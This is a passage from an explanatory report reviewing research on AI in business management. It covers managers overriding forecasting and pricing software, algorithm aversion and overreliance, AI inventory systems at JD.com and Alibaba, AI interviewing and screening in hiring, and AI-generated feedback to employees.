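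Some bad overrides come from pressure rather than poor judgement. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a non-randomised study of one product category at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations, and in 38% of all decisions they made an override that was probably a mistake. Their changes were more useful for new products and those with volatile demand. But some of the stores belonged to independent owners who were careful with cash and regarded the software as a sales ploy. Managers' overrides reduced the stock 37% of the time for these stores, often leaving out products that would probably have sold, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. More accurate software would not solve that problem, so the researchers suggest changing the owners' incentives, for example by supplying stock that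 they pay for only once it sells.

### Why Zara's managers ignored the price advice

Software can't improve managers' decisions if they ignore its advice. In 2008 the Spanish fashion chain Zara tested software that recommends price cuts in clearance sales, and revenue from the sales rose by nearly 6% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced it elsewhere but left the final decision to each country's manager. The company expected these managers to follow the advice because they earned more when revenue rose. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed it in 61.0% of decisions in countries where Zara owned the stores and in 46.4% where a franchise did.

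Before the software was introduced, managers cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and merged price groups to have fewer prices to set. They kept doing both afterwards. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the median manager cut it by about 20%. Franchise managers set a lower price than recommended in 38.5% of decisions and a higher one in 15.1%. The slower a group of products was selling, the more likely managers were to depart from the recommendations. Earning the most revenue sometimes means ending the sale with unsold clothes, which is hard for managers to accept when the weekly report is full of stock figures.

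When they had more prices to set, managers in countries where Zara owns its stores overrode the software more often, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less. The researchers suggest that franchise managers may have seen the software as a tool for complicated cases.

Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it began to show managers how much they had earned relative to the full-price value of their stock, the measure the software was designed to maximise. This had no measurable effect. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year as a benchmark. The share of advice that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, relative to managers in countries where Zara ran its own stores.

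Every manager received each change at the same time, so the estimate assumes that franchises and own-store countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Compliance rose by 15 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by nearly five among the most compliant quarter. Chance variation would produce some of that pattern, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time. Zara's clearance revenue measure also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other changes over those three years could explain the improvement. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that following the software raises revenue. The data also don't show how often managers who accepted a price would have chosen it anyway.

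### Distrust after seeing a mistake

People also reject good advice for reasons other than habit. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people lose confidence in a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In most of its five experiments, participants acted as university admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well business students had done. A model built from the same data made its own predictions. Participants first saw the model's accuracy, their own, both, or neither. Then they chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus.

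The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four experiments that could test this, the same was true even of people who had watched the model beat the human forecaster. Seeing the larger human errors didn't consistently reduce confidence in human forecasts. The reluctance to bet on the model is called algorithm aversion.

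The participants were mostly young people in a university laboratory or paid online workers, and they made a single choice for a few dollars. A manager who uses a forecasting system for years might learn to tolerate its errors. Later work has also found that aversion to algorithms isn't universal. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises research in which people were more willing to follow the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. It also reports that aversion is often stronger among experts, which would include many managers.

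People are more willing to follow an algorithm when they have some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment at a company that operates drinks vending machines. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but more willing once it took their own forecasts into account. Letting merchants adjust a forecast, as in the 2025 car-parts experiment, may therefore both bring in what they know and make them more willing to accept the result.

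### Trusting too much

Managers can also accept advice they should have questioned. In the experiment most often cited for this, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. They had to pick out the candidates with strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their choices because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. All the tools were predictive, and recruiters knew how accurate theirs was.

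Recruiters with the 85% tool followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% tool, and their judgements were worse. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people check a recommendation only if it is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. If recruiters check only when the chance of error is above 20%, they will check the 75% tool's recommendations but accept the 85% tool's without checking. Assuming that checking always reveals the truth, recruiters with the 75% tool will be right every time, while those with the 85% tool will be right only 85% of the time.

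In practice, recruiters were not good at judging when to overrule the AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with a tool that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. Recruiters with the better tool would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They may have paid less attention, but they also rejected a lot of good advice, so the figures fit algorithm aversion at least as well as excessive trust.

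The two groups differed significantly only on a measure that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, and then only barely. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two tools in different words as well as with different percentages, and doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though the findings on time and effort seem safer. Both imperfect tools improved accuracy on average in Dell'Acqua's results, but some popular accounts overstate the findings. Collins quotes the book *Co-Intelligence*, by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

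The recruiters also had little chance to make useful overrides, because the design gave them few ways to learn something that the tool did not know. They never met the candidates and had to ignore everything except mathematical ability. The experiment shows that better software can make people less attentive, but it is poor evidence that a firm should choose worse software.

### What researchers have tested with generative AI

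The override studies at the 15 employers, the car-parts retailers, Zara and Zalando all tested predictive tools, so they don't show whether firms become more or less profitable when managers overrule a chatbot or an AI agent.

Excessive trust is the exception. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some consultants at Boston Consulting Group could use GPT-4, a 2023 model. On a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond the model's ability, consultants who used it reached the right answer less often than those who worked without it. Mollick, one of the researchers, connects this result to the recruiter experiment in a passage published by Big Think. The consultant experiment is better evidence of excessive trust than the recruiter experiment, because the consultants would have done better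 without the tool. But they were solving a set problem, with no record of earlier advice to learn from and no profit to measure.

Lessons from predictive tools may not carry over to generative ones. Zalando could score its managers' overrides because it had predictions for thousands of similar prices. A manager who asks a chatbot whether to close a shop has no such record and may be able to judge the answer only by how convincing it sounds. But a generative system accepts information in ordinary language, so the bakery manager could mention the festival before asking for a recommendation, instead of overruling one that ignored it. That would resemble the 2025 car-parts experiment, where human knowledge was added before the calculation and profits rose.

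## Has AI improved supply chains and stock control?

Tmall, a shopping site run by the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, regularly decides how much stock to order for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Buyers at a retailer that large can't study each order as the car-parts merchants did, so software works out most of them. Newer AI orders better than older software at two Chinese online retailers, though the gains are smaller than the headline figures. The evidence on buying from suppliers, running warehouses and planning with generative AI is much thinner.

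### Why the best order differs from expected demand

Suppose a shop orders Christmas puddings once, in November. Each sale it misses for lack of stock costs €6, and each pudding left over costs €2. Customers will want between 100 and 200 puddings, with every number in that range equally likely. The shop should order more than the average demand of 150.

The 150th pudding will sell half the time. Ordering it saves €3 on average and wastes €1, so it is worth ordering. The 175th will sell only a quarter of the time, so the average saving and the average waste are both €1.50. Any pudding after that loses money on average, so the best order is 175, which covers demand 75% of the time. The general rule is to divide the cost of a lost sale by the sum of that cost and the cost of an unsold pudding, here 6 ÷ (6 + 2), and cover demand that often.

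| Order | Average number short | Average number left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.5 | 12.5 | €100 |
| 175 | 3.1 | 28.1 | €75 |

Even a perfect forecast of average demand would leave the shop paying a third more than it needs to.

An online retailer has a harder problem because it reorders every few days, so today's order affects how much it should order next week, and because delivery times vary. No simple formula gives the best order size for this problem.

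### Two steps or one

Most firms first forecast demand and delivery times, then put the forecasts into an ordering formula. An ordinary forecasting model doesn't take costs into account, so it counts a forecast 10 puddings too high and one 10 too low as equal errors, although over-ordering by 10 costs €20 and under-ordering by 10 costs €60. Firms can reduce this problem by forecasting the range of likely demand, but that is difficult for thousands of products at once, and errors about demand and delivery times can compound in the ordering formula.

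A one-step model takes in past sales, promotions, the season, delivery records and current stock, and outputs an order. To train one, researchers need examples of good orders, but a firm's records contain only the orders it placed. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023) calculated in hindsight the best order for each past order date, using what customers went on to buy and when deliveries came.

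For example, say deliveries arrive eight days apart, customers wait for late goods, and a unit costs €6 for each day it is short and €2 for each day it is held. Stocking a unit for the sixth day costs €10 in holding and saves €18 in shortages. Stocking one for the eighth day costs €14 and saves only €6. The seventh day breaks even, so the best order would have covered the first six or seven days. Qi and colleagues then trained a neural network to match these hindsight orders as closely as possible using only what the firm knew on the day. On past data for 24,333 food products, the network's orders cost 23% more than the best orders in hindsight. Two-step methods built from the same kinds of network cost 36–38% more.

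Reinforcement learning software learns to order stock without examples of good orders. It replays past sales, tries different orders, and receives a penalty when stock runs out or sits too long. Results depend heavily on technical settings that take a long time to tune. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, made the method work at Alibaba by building in two old rules of stock control. Under the first, the software sets a target level of stock and orders the difference between that target and what the firm already has or is expecting. With a target of 175 and 120 units in hand or on the way, it orders 55. Under the second, the target depends directly on recent and forecast sales, so stronger demand leads to larger orders. In a test on past data, the version without these rules had a share of days out of stock that was 10 percentage points higher, and it held enough extra stock to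 cover six more days of sales.

People still decide what the software should aim for. In that test, Alibaba considered cutting the share of days without stock by one percentage point about as valuable as holding two fewer days' worth of stock.

### Live tests at JD.com and Alibaba

Qi and colleagues tested their model at JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, for 30 days from March 30, 2020. The model ordered 1,052 products, such as tea sets and baking ingredients, at 12 distribution centres. JD.com's marketing and retail team volunteered these products, and the researchers compared them with similar ones that stayed on JD.com's two-step system. The products ordered by the model ran out on 17% of days, against 26% for the others, and cost 26% less to hold.

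Even after matching, the volunteered products' holding costs were about 13% lower than the comparison group's in the month before the test. Comparing the changes in the two groups instead of their levels gives a reduction in holding cost of about 16%, and the estimated improvement in availability rises to 11 percentage points.

Alibaba first tried DeepStock in July 2024 on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, stock of these products fell by 9.5 days' worth of sales, and they ran out slightly less often. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems. Some of those problems would probably have eased anyway, and others may have been unusually easy to fix.

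The April 2025 rollout is a better guide. DeepStock took over all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, which left no good comparison group, so Alibaba simulated what its old system would have done that month. Stock was lower by one day's supply for imported products and two days' for domestic ones, with no clear change in how often products ran out. The reduction was about four days for the fastest-selling domestic products and less than one for the slowest. Alibaba estimates that it holds 350 million yuan less stock, about 7% of the total. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, puts that reduction at $50 million. It saves about $1.8 million a year in capital costs.

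In September 2025, JD.com tested a model that combines deep learning with operations research, the mathematics of finding the best decision under constraints. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, describe how it works. A simulator first replays past sales with every possible order size. An optimisation model then picks the orders that keep stock lowest without losing too many sales, and a neural network learns to imitate those orders. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the network, rewarding it for staying close to the optimisation model's orders and for beating them in the simulator.

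JD.com's managers chose 331 snack products for the test, and the researchers again matched them with similar products. The test products had 30% lower holding cost, 5.3 fewer days of stock, and availability 2.3 percentage points higher. The researchers also compared each group with its own figures for September 2024, when both used the old system. Holding cost had since risen by 22% in the comparison group and by 3.7% in the test group, so the model lowered it by about 15% relative to the trend. The table uses these more cautious comparisons where available.

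| Test | Compared with | Stock, in days of sales | Days in stock | Holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD.com, spring 2020 | Matched products, change since previous month | −1.8 | +11 points | about −16% |
| Alibaba, July 2024 | Other imported products, change since before the pilot | −9.5 | +0.8 points | not reported |
| Alibaba, April 2025 | Simulation of the old system | −1 (imported), −2 (domestic) | no clear change | not reported |
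| JD.com, September 2025 | Matched products, change since previous year | −4.1 | +0.5 points | about −15% |

None of these tests assigned products at random, and the retailers ran them and helped evaluate them. Retailer employees were four of the seven people who wrote up the 2020 test, three of the seven for DeepStock and six of the nine for JD.com's 2025 test. Retailers also have little reason to publish failed pilots. Still, holding less stock usually means running out more often, and stock fell in all four comparisons with no sign of more shortages, so it is unlikely that the models simply ordered less.

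The firms' old systems were already automatic, and JD.com's already used machine-learning forecasts. The tests therefore compare newer AI with older AI. In these tests the newer systems performed better, but there is little sign that management routines changed.

JD.com also uses a one-step model to divide stock between its large regional warehouses and the smaller ones near customers. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-Driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on past data, the model raised the share of demand that the smaller warehouses could meet by about one percentage point, while lost sales across the region rose very slightly. The company attributes savings of about $28 million to this model and a new method for choosing which products to keep near customers, but gives no comparison group for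 that figure.

### Asking suppliers for a price

Suppliers may also respond to dealing with a machine. Cui, Li and Zhang tested this with a trading company in *AI and Procurement*, before generative AI was in common use. According to Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence, too*, they messaged suppliers on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform, to ask for prices. The requests came from a woman, a man or a chatbot, and some indicated that the buyer used a smart algorithm to choose among suppliers.

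Without that signal, suppliers quoted the chatbot higher prices than they quoted either human buyer. With it, their quotes to the chatbot fell. Suppliers plausibly assumed that a plain chatbot wouldn't compare offers, and took the signal to mean they had competition. The lower prices came from suppliers' beliefs about the buyer, so they aren't evidence that an algorithm chooses suppliers well. The effect may also fade once every buyer sends the same signal. The experiment measured only quotes, which may change during negotiation.

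### Giving out work in a warehouse

Algorithmic management is common in warehouses, where software tells workers what to pick and how to pack it. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on the practice, which ran for 15 days in an Alibaba warehouse. Half the workers received their lists of items from a person, and the other half scanned a barcode and got a list that appeared to come from an algorithm. The second group was much more productive, even though the same rule set the lists for both groups.

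Workers who thought an algorithm assigned their picking lists worked 16–18% more efficiently than those who thought a person did, and they rated the process as much fairer. A second field experiment with different workers gave similar results. However, UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* notes that the first involved only 50 workers. The warehouse also didn't normally have anyone handing out lists. Workers took them from a pile on a table, so the gain over the usual practice could be smaller.

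The benefit may also depend on the work being uniform. Each picker's list had about 20 items, so managers had little to do beyond sharing the lists out fairly. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time was five percentage points lower with the algorithm. Suggesting a completion date for each case raised that share by about four points. The researchers point to managers' discretion in matching cases to analysts, which matters more when cases and analysts differ. This was a public agency, but many firms have similar work.

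*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports another Alibaba experiment, on packers who ignored the software's instructions. They did so for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they saw a better solution and sometimes because the instructions were too hard to follow. Researchers used machine learning to predict when a packer would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance, rather than blocking bad overrides as Zalando did. They assigned orders at random to the new or the old software. For the packages it targeted, the new software cut switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%.

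### Language models as buyers and planners

Language models can use facts that ordering formulas leave out, such as the bakery's street festival, but researchers have mostly tested them outside real firms. *AI Agents for Inventory Control (2026)* compares language models, standard ordering methods and 69 participants in a classroom. *Advancing AI Negotiations (2025)* reports on about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents, which followed instructions written by entrants in an international competition. Real suppliers have costs to cover and may want to keep a customer for years.

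In a supply chain, small changes in what customers buy often cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity (2026)*, language-model agents running a simulated chain also produced this effect, even though demand was simple and the agents could see it. Their orders were much steadier than people's, so they may improve on human planners, but replacing each planner with an agent would not by itself eliminate the bullwhip effect.

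*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings in a Multi-Echelon Supply Chain* (November 2026) still used a simulation of four companies, each run by a separate agent that could not see the others' stock. It is not yet clear whether agents save money in real purchasing.

### How far the results carry over

For most firms, computing power is not the main obstacle to adopting systems like those of JD.com and Alibaba. JD.com's 2025 model has under a million parameters and trained in less than a day on one graphics processor, but it relied on the company's detailed simulator and long sales records. Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning needed a dedicated team of scientists, while its two-step models needed engineers and only one or two scientists.

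Shops also have costs that an online warehouse may not. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment (2010)* examined five supermarkets whose managers regularly moved the software's suggested orders from busy days to quiet ones. These changes seem to have improved on the software's suggestions, which ignored the work of unpacking and shelving. For the 2025 test, JD.com's managers chose products for which people rarely changed the software's orders, so the test provides little evidence about products where local knowledge matters.

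Alibaba's annual saving in capital costs is about 0.27% of the value of its stock. At the same rate, a firm with €1 million of stock would save about €2,700 a year, too little to pay a data scientist. This estimate excludes savings on storage, waste and lost sales, which could be larger. Still, the small saving in capital costs helps to explain why sourcing and distribution are among the least common uses of AI in American firms.

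A firm that still orders from memory could gain far more than JD.com or Alibaba did, because it starts from a worse system. But much of that gain may not require AI. In the pudding example, ordering 175 instead of 150 cut the expected cost by a quarter, and the calculation needed only a rough idea of demand and one division.

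## Has AI improved hiring and the evaluation of staff?

Hiring decisions are harder to check than sales forecasts. An employer may wait years to learn whether it hired the right person, and it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. Researchers who test AI in hiring therefore tend to measure earlier outcomes, such as who gets an offer or who is still in the job after a month. On those measures, AI that conducts interviews has done at least as well as human recruiters. There is much less evidence on AI that evaluates existing staff.

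### What AI does at each stage

Firms can use AI at every stage of hiring, and the older predictive tools do different work from the newer generative ones.

| Stage | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing (finding people who might suit the job) | Ranks profiles on job sites | Searches the web for candidates and drafts messages to them |
| Résumé screening | Scores each application | Reads the résumé and explains what supports its rating |
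| Interviewing | Scores recorded answers | Talks to applicants and asks follow-up questions |
| Final choice | Gives recruiters a score to weigh | Summarises the evidence for recruiters |

Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 representative works on these tools in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* and found none showing that software can safely make the final hiring decision alone. In the interview experiments described below, people made that decision.

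The evidence on sourcing candidates is hard to interpret because many tests count clicks and replies. Zhao and Wei point out that such records don't separate who is qualified from whom recruiters prefer and whom the software showed them. A recruiter may contact the person at the top of a list mainly because the software put that person there.

### Why a model trained on past hires repeats past choices

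A résumé screener usually learns from records of which applicants did well in a firm's hiring process. If recruiters favoured graduates of one college, the model will favour them too, whether or not they were better at the job. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, mention a case at Amazon, where a screening algorithm marked résumés down for containing the word "women", as in "women's chess club". Training on job performance instead of recruiters' decisions would solve only part of the problem, because the firm has performance records only for the people it hired.

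Suppose a bakery chain has interviewed 200 applicants with catering certificates and found 60% good enough to hire. It has also interviewed four former warehouse workers and found two good enough, or 50%. A model that selects applicants by past success rates will always pick the certificate holders. But four interviews are very little evidence, and the true rate for warehouse workers could easily be 75% or 30%. Because the model never selects them, it gets no new data about them, so retraining it every month wouldn't help.

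Li and colleagues solve this by giving a bonus to groups whose estimates are uncertain, so that the firm uses some of its interviews to learn about them. A simple version adds one standard error, which measures how far an estimate could be off by chance. Certificate holders then score 60 + 3.5 = 63.5, and warehouse workers score 50 + 25 = 75, so the warehouse workers get interviews. If only three of the next ten are good enough, their score drops to about 48 and the chain goes back to interviewing certificate holders. It will have found about three fewer good candidates than if it had interviewed certificate holders throughout. If eight of the ten are good enough, the chain has found a better source of staff than certificate holders.

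The researchers tested this on one large company's past applications. According to MIT Sloan, the company offered jobs to only 10% of the people it interviewed, so better screening could have saved many interviews. They compared a model trained once on old data, a model that kept updating, and a model with the exploration bonus. The model with the bonus picked a more diverse group of applicants than the company's own process had, and they were more likely to get an offer. The other two models also raised the offer rate, but they chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

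This was a simulation, so the researchers had to estimate how candidates the company never interviewed would have done. They also measured success by whether a candidate got an offer, so if the company's interviewers were biased, an algorithm that learned their preferences faster would also learn their bias faster.

### When applicants use AI too

A tailored cover letter used to be evidence of an applicant's interest because it took effort to write. Someone who really wanted a job at a bakery chain was more likely than someone sending fifty applications a day to read about the company and explain why it appealed to them. Now a chatbot can write a tailored letter for either applicant in seconds.

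*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines an online job platform that gave workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, and employers called them back more often. But once the tool was available, the link between a well-matched letter and a callback weakened by 51%, and employers paid more attention to work history. AI therefore helps an individual applicant but makes cover letters less useful to employers.

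Scoring résumés by keyword can leave too many applicants tied for the top score. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes a recruitment platform that advertised one job for a junior software developer and received applications from 34,493 people. Software scored each résumé by its keywords, and more applicants got a perfect score than there were final interviews available.

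Among applicants who took an AI interview, 21% had listed at least one required programming skill in which the AI found no ability. An outside developer checked a sample of 60 interviews and agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings. Where they disagreed, the developer gave lower ratings. An employer choosing by résumé alone would therefore interview many people who lack skills they claim. These results don't show that AI wrote the résumés, since people exaggerated long before ChatGPT.

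### A test with 67,000 applications

Interviews can catch such claims, but they take up recruiters' time. An AI interviewer takes up much less of it. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested one with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent that introduced itself as AI, or a choice between the two. Both interviewers followed the same guide. Every applicant then had to take a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter always made the decision.

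The table compares the 13,557 applications that went to a human interviewer with the 40,103 that went to the AI. The counts come from an earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025).

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers, 18% more of them started jobs, and 17% more were still employed after a month. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had expected AI interviews to lead to more offers.

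The gain in the last figure came before people started work, because more of those interviewed by AI received offers, and more of those who accepted turned up and passed the client's checks. Among people who started, 82% in both groups were still there a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that among people who started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay, but in the paper that 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

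There is no sign that the extra hires after AI interviews were worse, as they should have been if recruiters had lowered their standards. For every thousand applications, the AI group had about ten more offers and eight more people at work a month later. The 2026 version adds that the people hired were no less productive.

How much another firm would gain depends on how it hires. PSG has a steady stream of vacancies and makes an offer to any applicant who is good enough and fits an opening, so if more applicants prove good enough, it fills more jobs from the same pool. A bakery with one vacancy will hire one person whether a person or an AI does the interviews, so it would gain only if the AI helped it choose someone better.

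### Why AI interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that the AI is more consistent than human recruiters. Suppose two applicants are equally good with angry customers, but one recruiter asks about this and the other, running late, skips the question. The applicants' files now differ because of the recruiters. An AI that covers the same topics with everyone removes this kind of noise, and it can still ask follow-up questions that suit the individual. The researchers call this "controlled variance".

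The interview guide had up to 14 topics. In the transcripts, the AI covered at least ten of them in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Applicants also spoke to the AI in ways that were associated with getting an offer in human interviews, such as having more exchanges with the interviewer.

But human recruiters also cut more interviews short because the applicant failed a basic requirement, such as living close enough to the job. Those interviews covered few topics without losing anything useful. The number of topics stopped predicting offers once the researchers accounted for test scores and other differences between applications. Consistency is a plausible explanation, but the experiment varied only who conducted the interview, so it can't show which feature of the AI interviews mattered.

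Some of the gain may also come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, while those who judged AI interviews had not taken part in the conversation. Recruiters gave AI interviews slightly higher scores, averaging 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90 for human interviews, entirely because they gave fewer of the lowest scores. When deciding after AI interviews, they also relied less on the interview and more on the language test. The experiment didn't include a group in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, which would have tested this explanation.

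### Breakdowns, delays and costs

The AI had technical failures in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with it. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from first interview contact to a decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human. The whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* says that recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews, but the paper measured how long applications waited, which may have little to do with how long recruiters spent reviewing them.

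The savings were small at Philippine wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 there and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier's price. An employer would recover a one-off set-up cost of $10,000 after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price and never at the highest. In a high-wage country, it would take 2,000–3,000 interviews. These estimates are rough and leave out any cost of the slower decisions.

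The results come from one recruitment firm and one kind of entry-level job, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. The firm supplied the data but had no say in the analysis. On August 1, 2025, after the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's Chief AI Economist. Google Cloud, which sells AI services, helped to fund the research. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results afterwards.

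### Better shortlists for software jobs

Aka and colleagues tested AI interviews for skilled work in a live search for a junior developer. They randomly assigned most applicants to a process that began with a 30–40 minute AI interview, and the rest to ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group, and a hiring manager interviewed them without knowing which group they came from. The manager passed 54% of the finalists from the AI process and 34% of the others.

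The 20-point gap is large, but it amounts to 19 people against 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 15 times in 100. The AI group was also nearly three times as large, so recruiters had more good candidates to choose from. The researchers estimate that this could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They invited 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. Recruiters then chose finalists from this group, but only some recruiters saw the AI's report. Because every candidate had taken the interview, any difference between the two sets of finalists had to come from the report. Of the finalists chosen by recruiters who saw it, 46% passed the blind interview, compared with 29% of those chosen from résumés and résumé scores alone. With 140 finalists in total, a gap this large would arise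 by chance about three times in 100.

The AI's report probably helps most where résumés are least informative. The researchers used the platform's past records to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often the prediction ranked a person who passed above one who failed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding the AI's ratings raised the figure from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs. The researchers therefore regard their results as the upper end of the benefit AI interviews can provide.

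Two of the four researchers list an affiliation with micro1, which makes the interview software. The random assignment and the blinding of the hiring managers protect against much of the bias this could cause, but failed tests could still have gone unpublished.

### Applicants who drop out

Three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview in the developer search didn't complete it. Aka and colleagues estimate that the process saved recruiters about 78 hours and took up about 4,170 hours of applicants' time, or 53 hours for every hour saved. Employers may not mind losing applicants who were never serious. There is some evidence that those who left were less serious, since applicants who completed the interview and failed it were more likely to have a new job five months later (21%) than those who never took it (16%).

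Recorded interviews put off some well-qualified applicants. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 3,300 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to one of three next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, though this group had only 94 people. Of those asked to record answers to set questions without an interviewer, only 40% did. Among applicants with a university degree, 87% continued when they only had to click and 41% when they had to record answers. Women were five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

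The AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would judge their recordings and others that people would, and the two groups differed by only about three points, which could be chance. In a separate survey experiment, people thought a recorded interview was less fair than a live one, and that an employer using one had probably invited more competitors.

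Philippine applicants reacted quite differently. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer over a human one. The AI could interview them immediately, day or night, and most of its interviews were much shorter than the one in the developer search. Applicants probably like an AI interview when it replaces a human one but dislike it when it adds a stage to the process.

Applicants who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores, so a firm could start to treat that choice as a bad sign. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on the same experiment, in which weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment once firms do this.

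### Bias

AI can make hiring more or less equal, depending partly on how developers train it. The ordinary résumé screeners in Li and colleagues' simulation selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The commercial tool that Avery and colleagues studied did the opposite. It scored transcripts of recorded interviews, and its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated for particular skills, rather than on employers' past hiring decisions.

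| | Share of all who completed | Top tenth by human score | Top tenth by AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 42% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 42% |

This shows that the human evaluators and the AI disagreed, but it can't show which was biased, because nobody knows who would have done the jobs best. The closest evidence comes from the applicants' LinkedIn profiles, which Avery and colleagues checked a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were seven percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with four points for the human score. The AI score predicted this about equally well for men and women, and for different ethnic groups.

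The AI therefore predicted better than the humans, but its score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. The humans were four professional evaluators who each scored about 250 recordings in 15 days, and an employer's own hiring managers might have done better or worse. Australian public research money funded the study.

Many firms have a person make the final decision, partly as a safeguard against biased software, but this only works if the person notices the bias. In a 2025 experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with similar résumés and different apparent ethnic backgrounds. Without AI, or with neutral AI advice, people chose applicants from each group at about equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

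These participants had no stake in the choice, and professional recruiters may be warier, as those in Dell'Acqua's experiment often were. Still, the result gives firms good reason to check the software's recommendations for bias instead of assuming recruiters will catch it.

### Feedback for people already in the job

Supervisors can observe only a small part of what their staff do, while software can analyse far more, especially where the work leaves a record, as in a call centre. In *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (2021), Tong, Jia and colleagues ran a field experiment inside one firm to test whether this helps. Some employees got feedback on their work from AI and others from human managers. The researchers separately varied whether employees were told that the feedback came from AI.

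The AI's feedback improved performance more than the managers' feedback did, but telling employees that it came from AI lowered their performance. The drop was smaller among people who had been with the firm longer. The software may have been good at finding what people should change, but they may have been less willing to listen when they knew the feedback came from AI. The study predates generative AI, and employees who now use chatbots every day may react differently.

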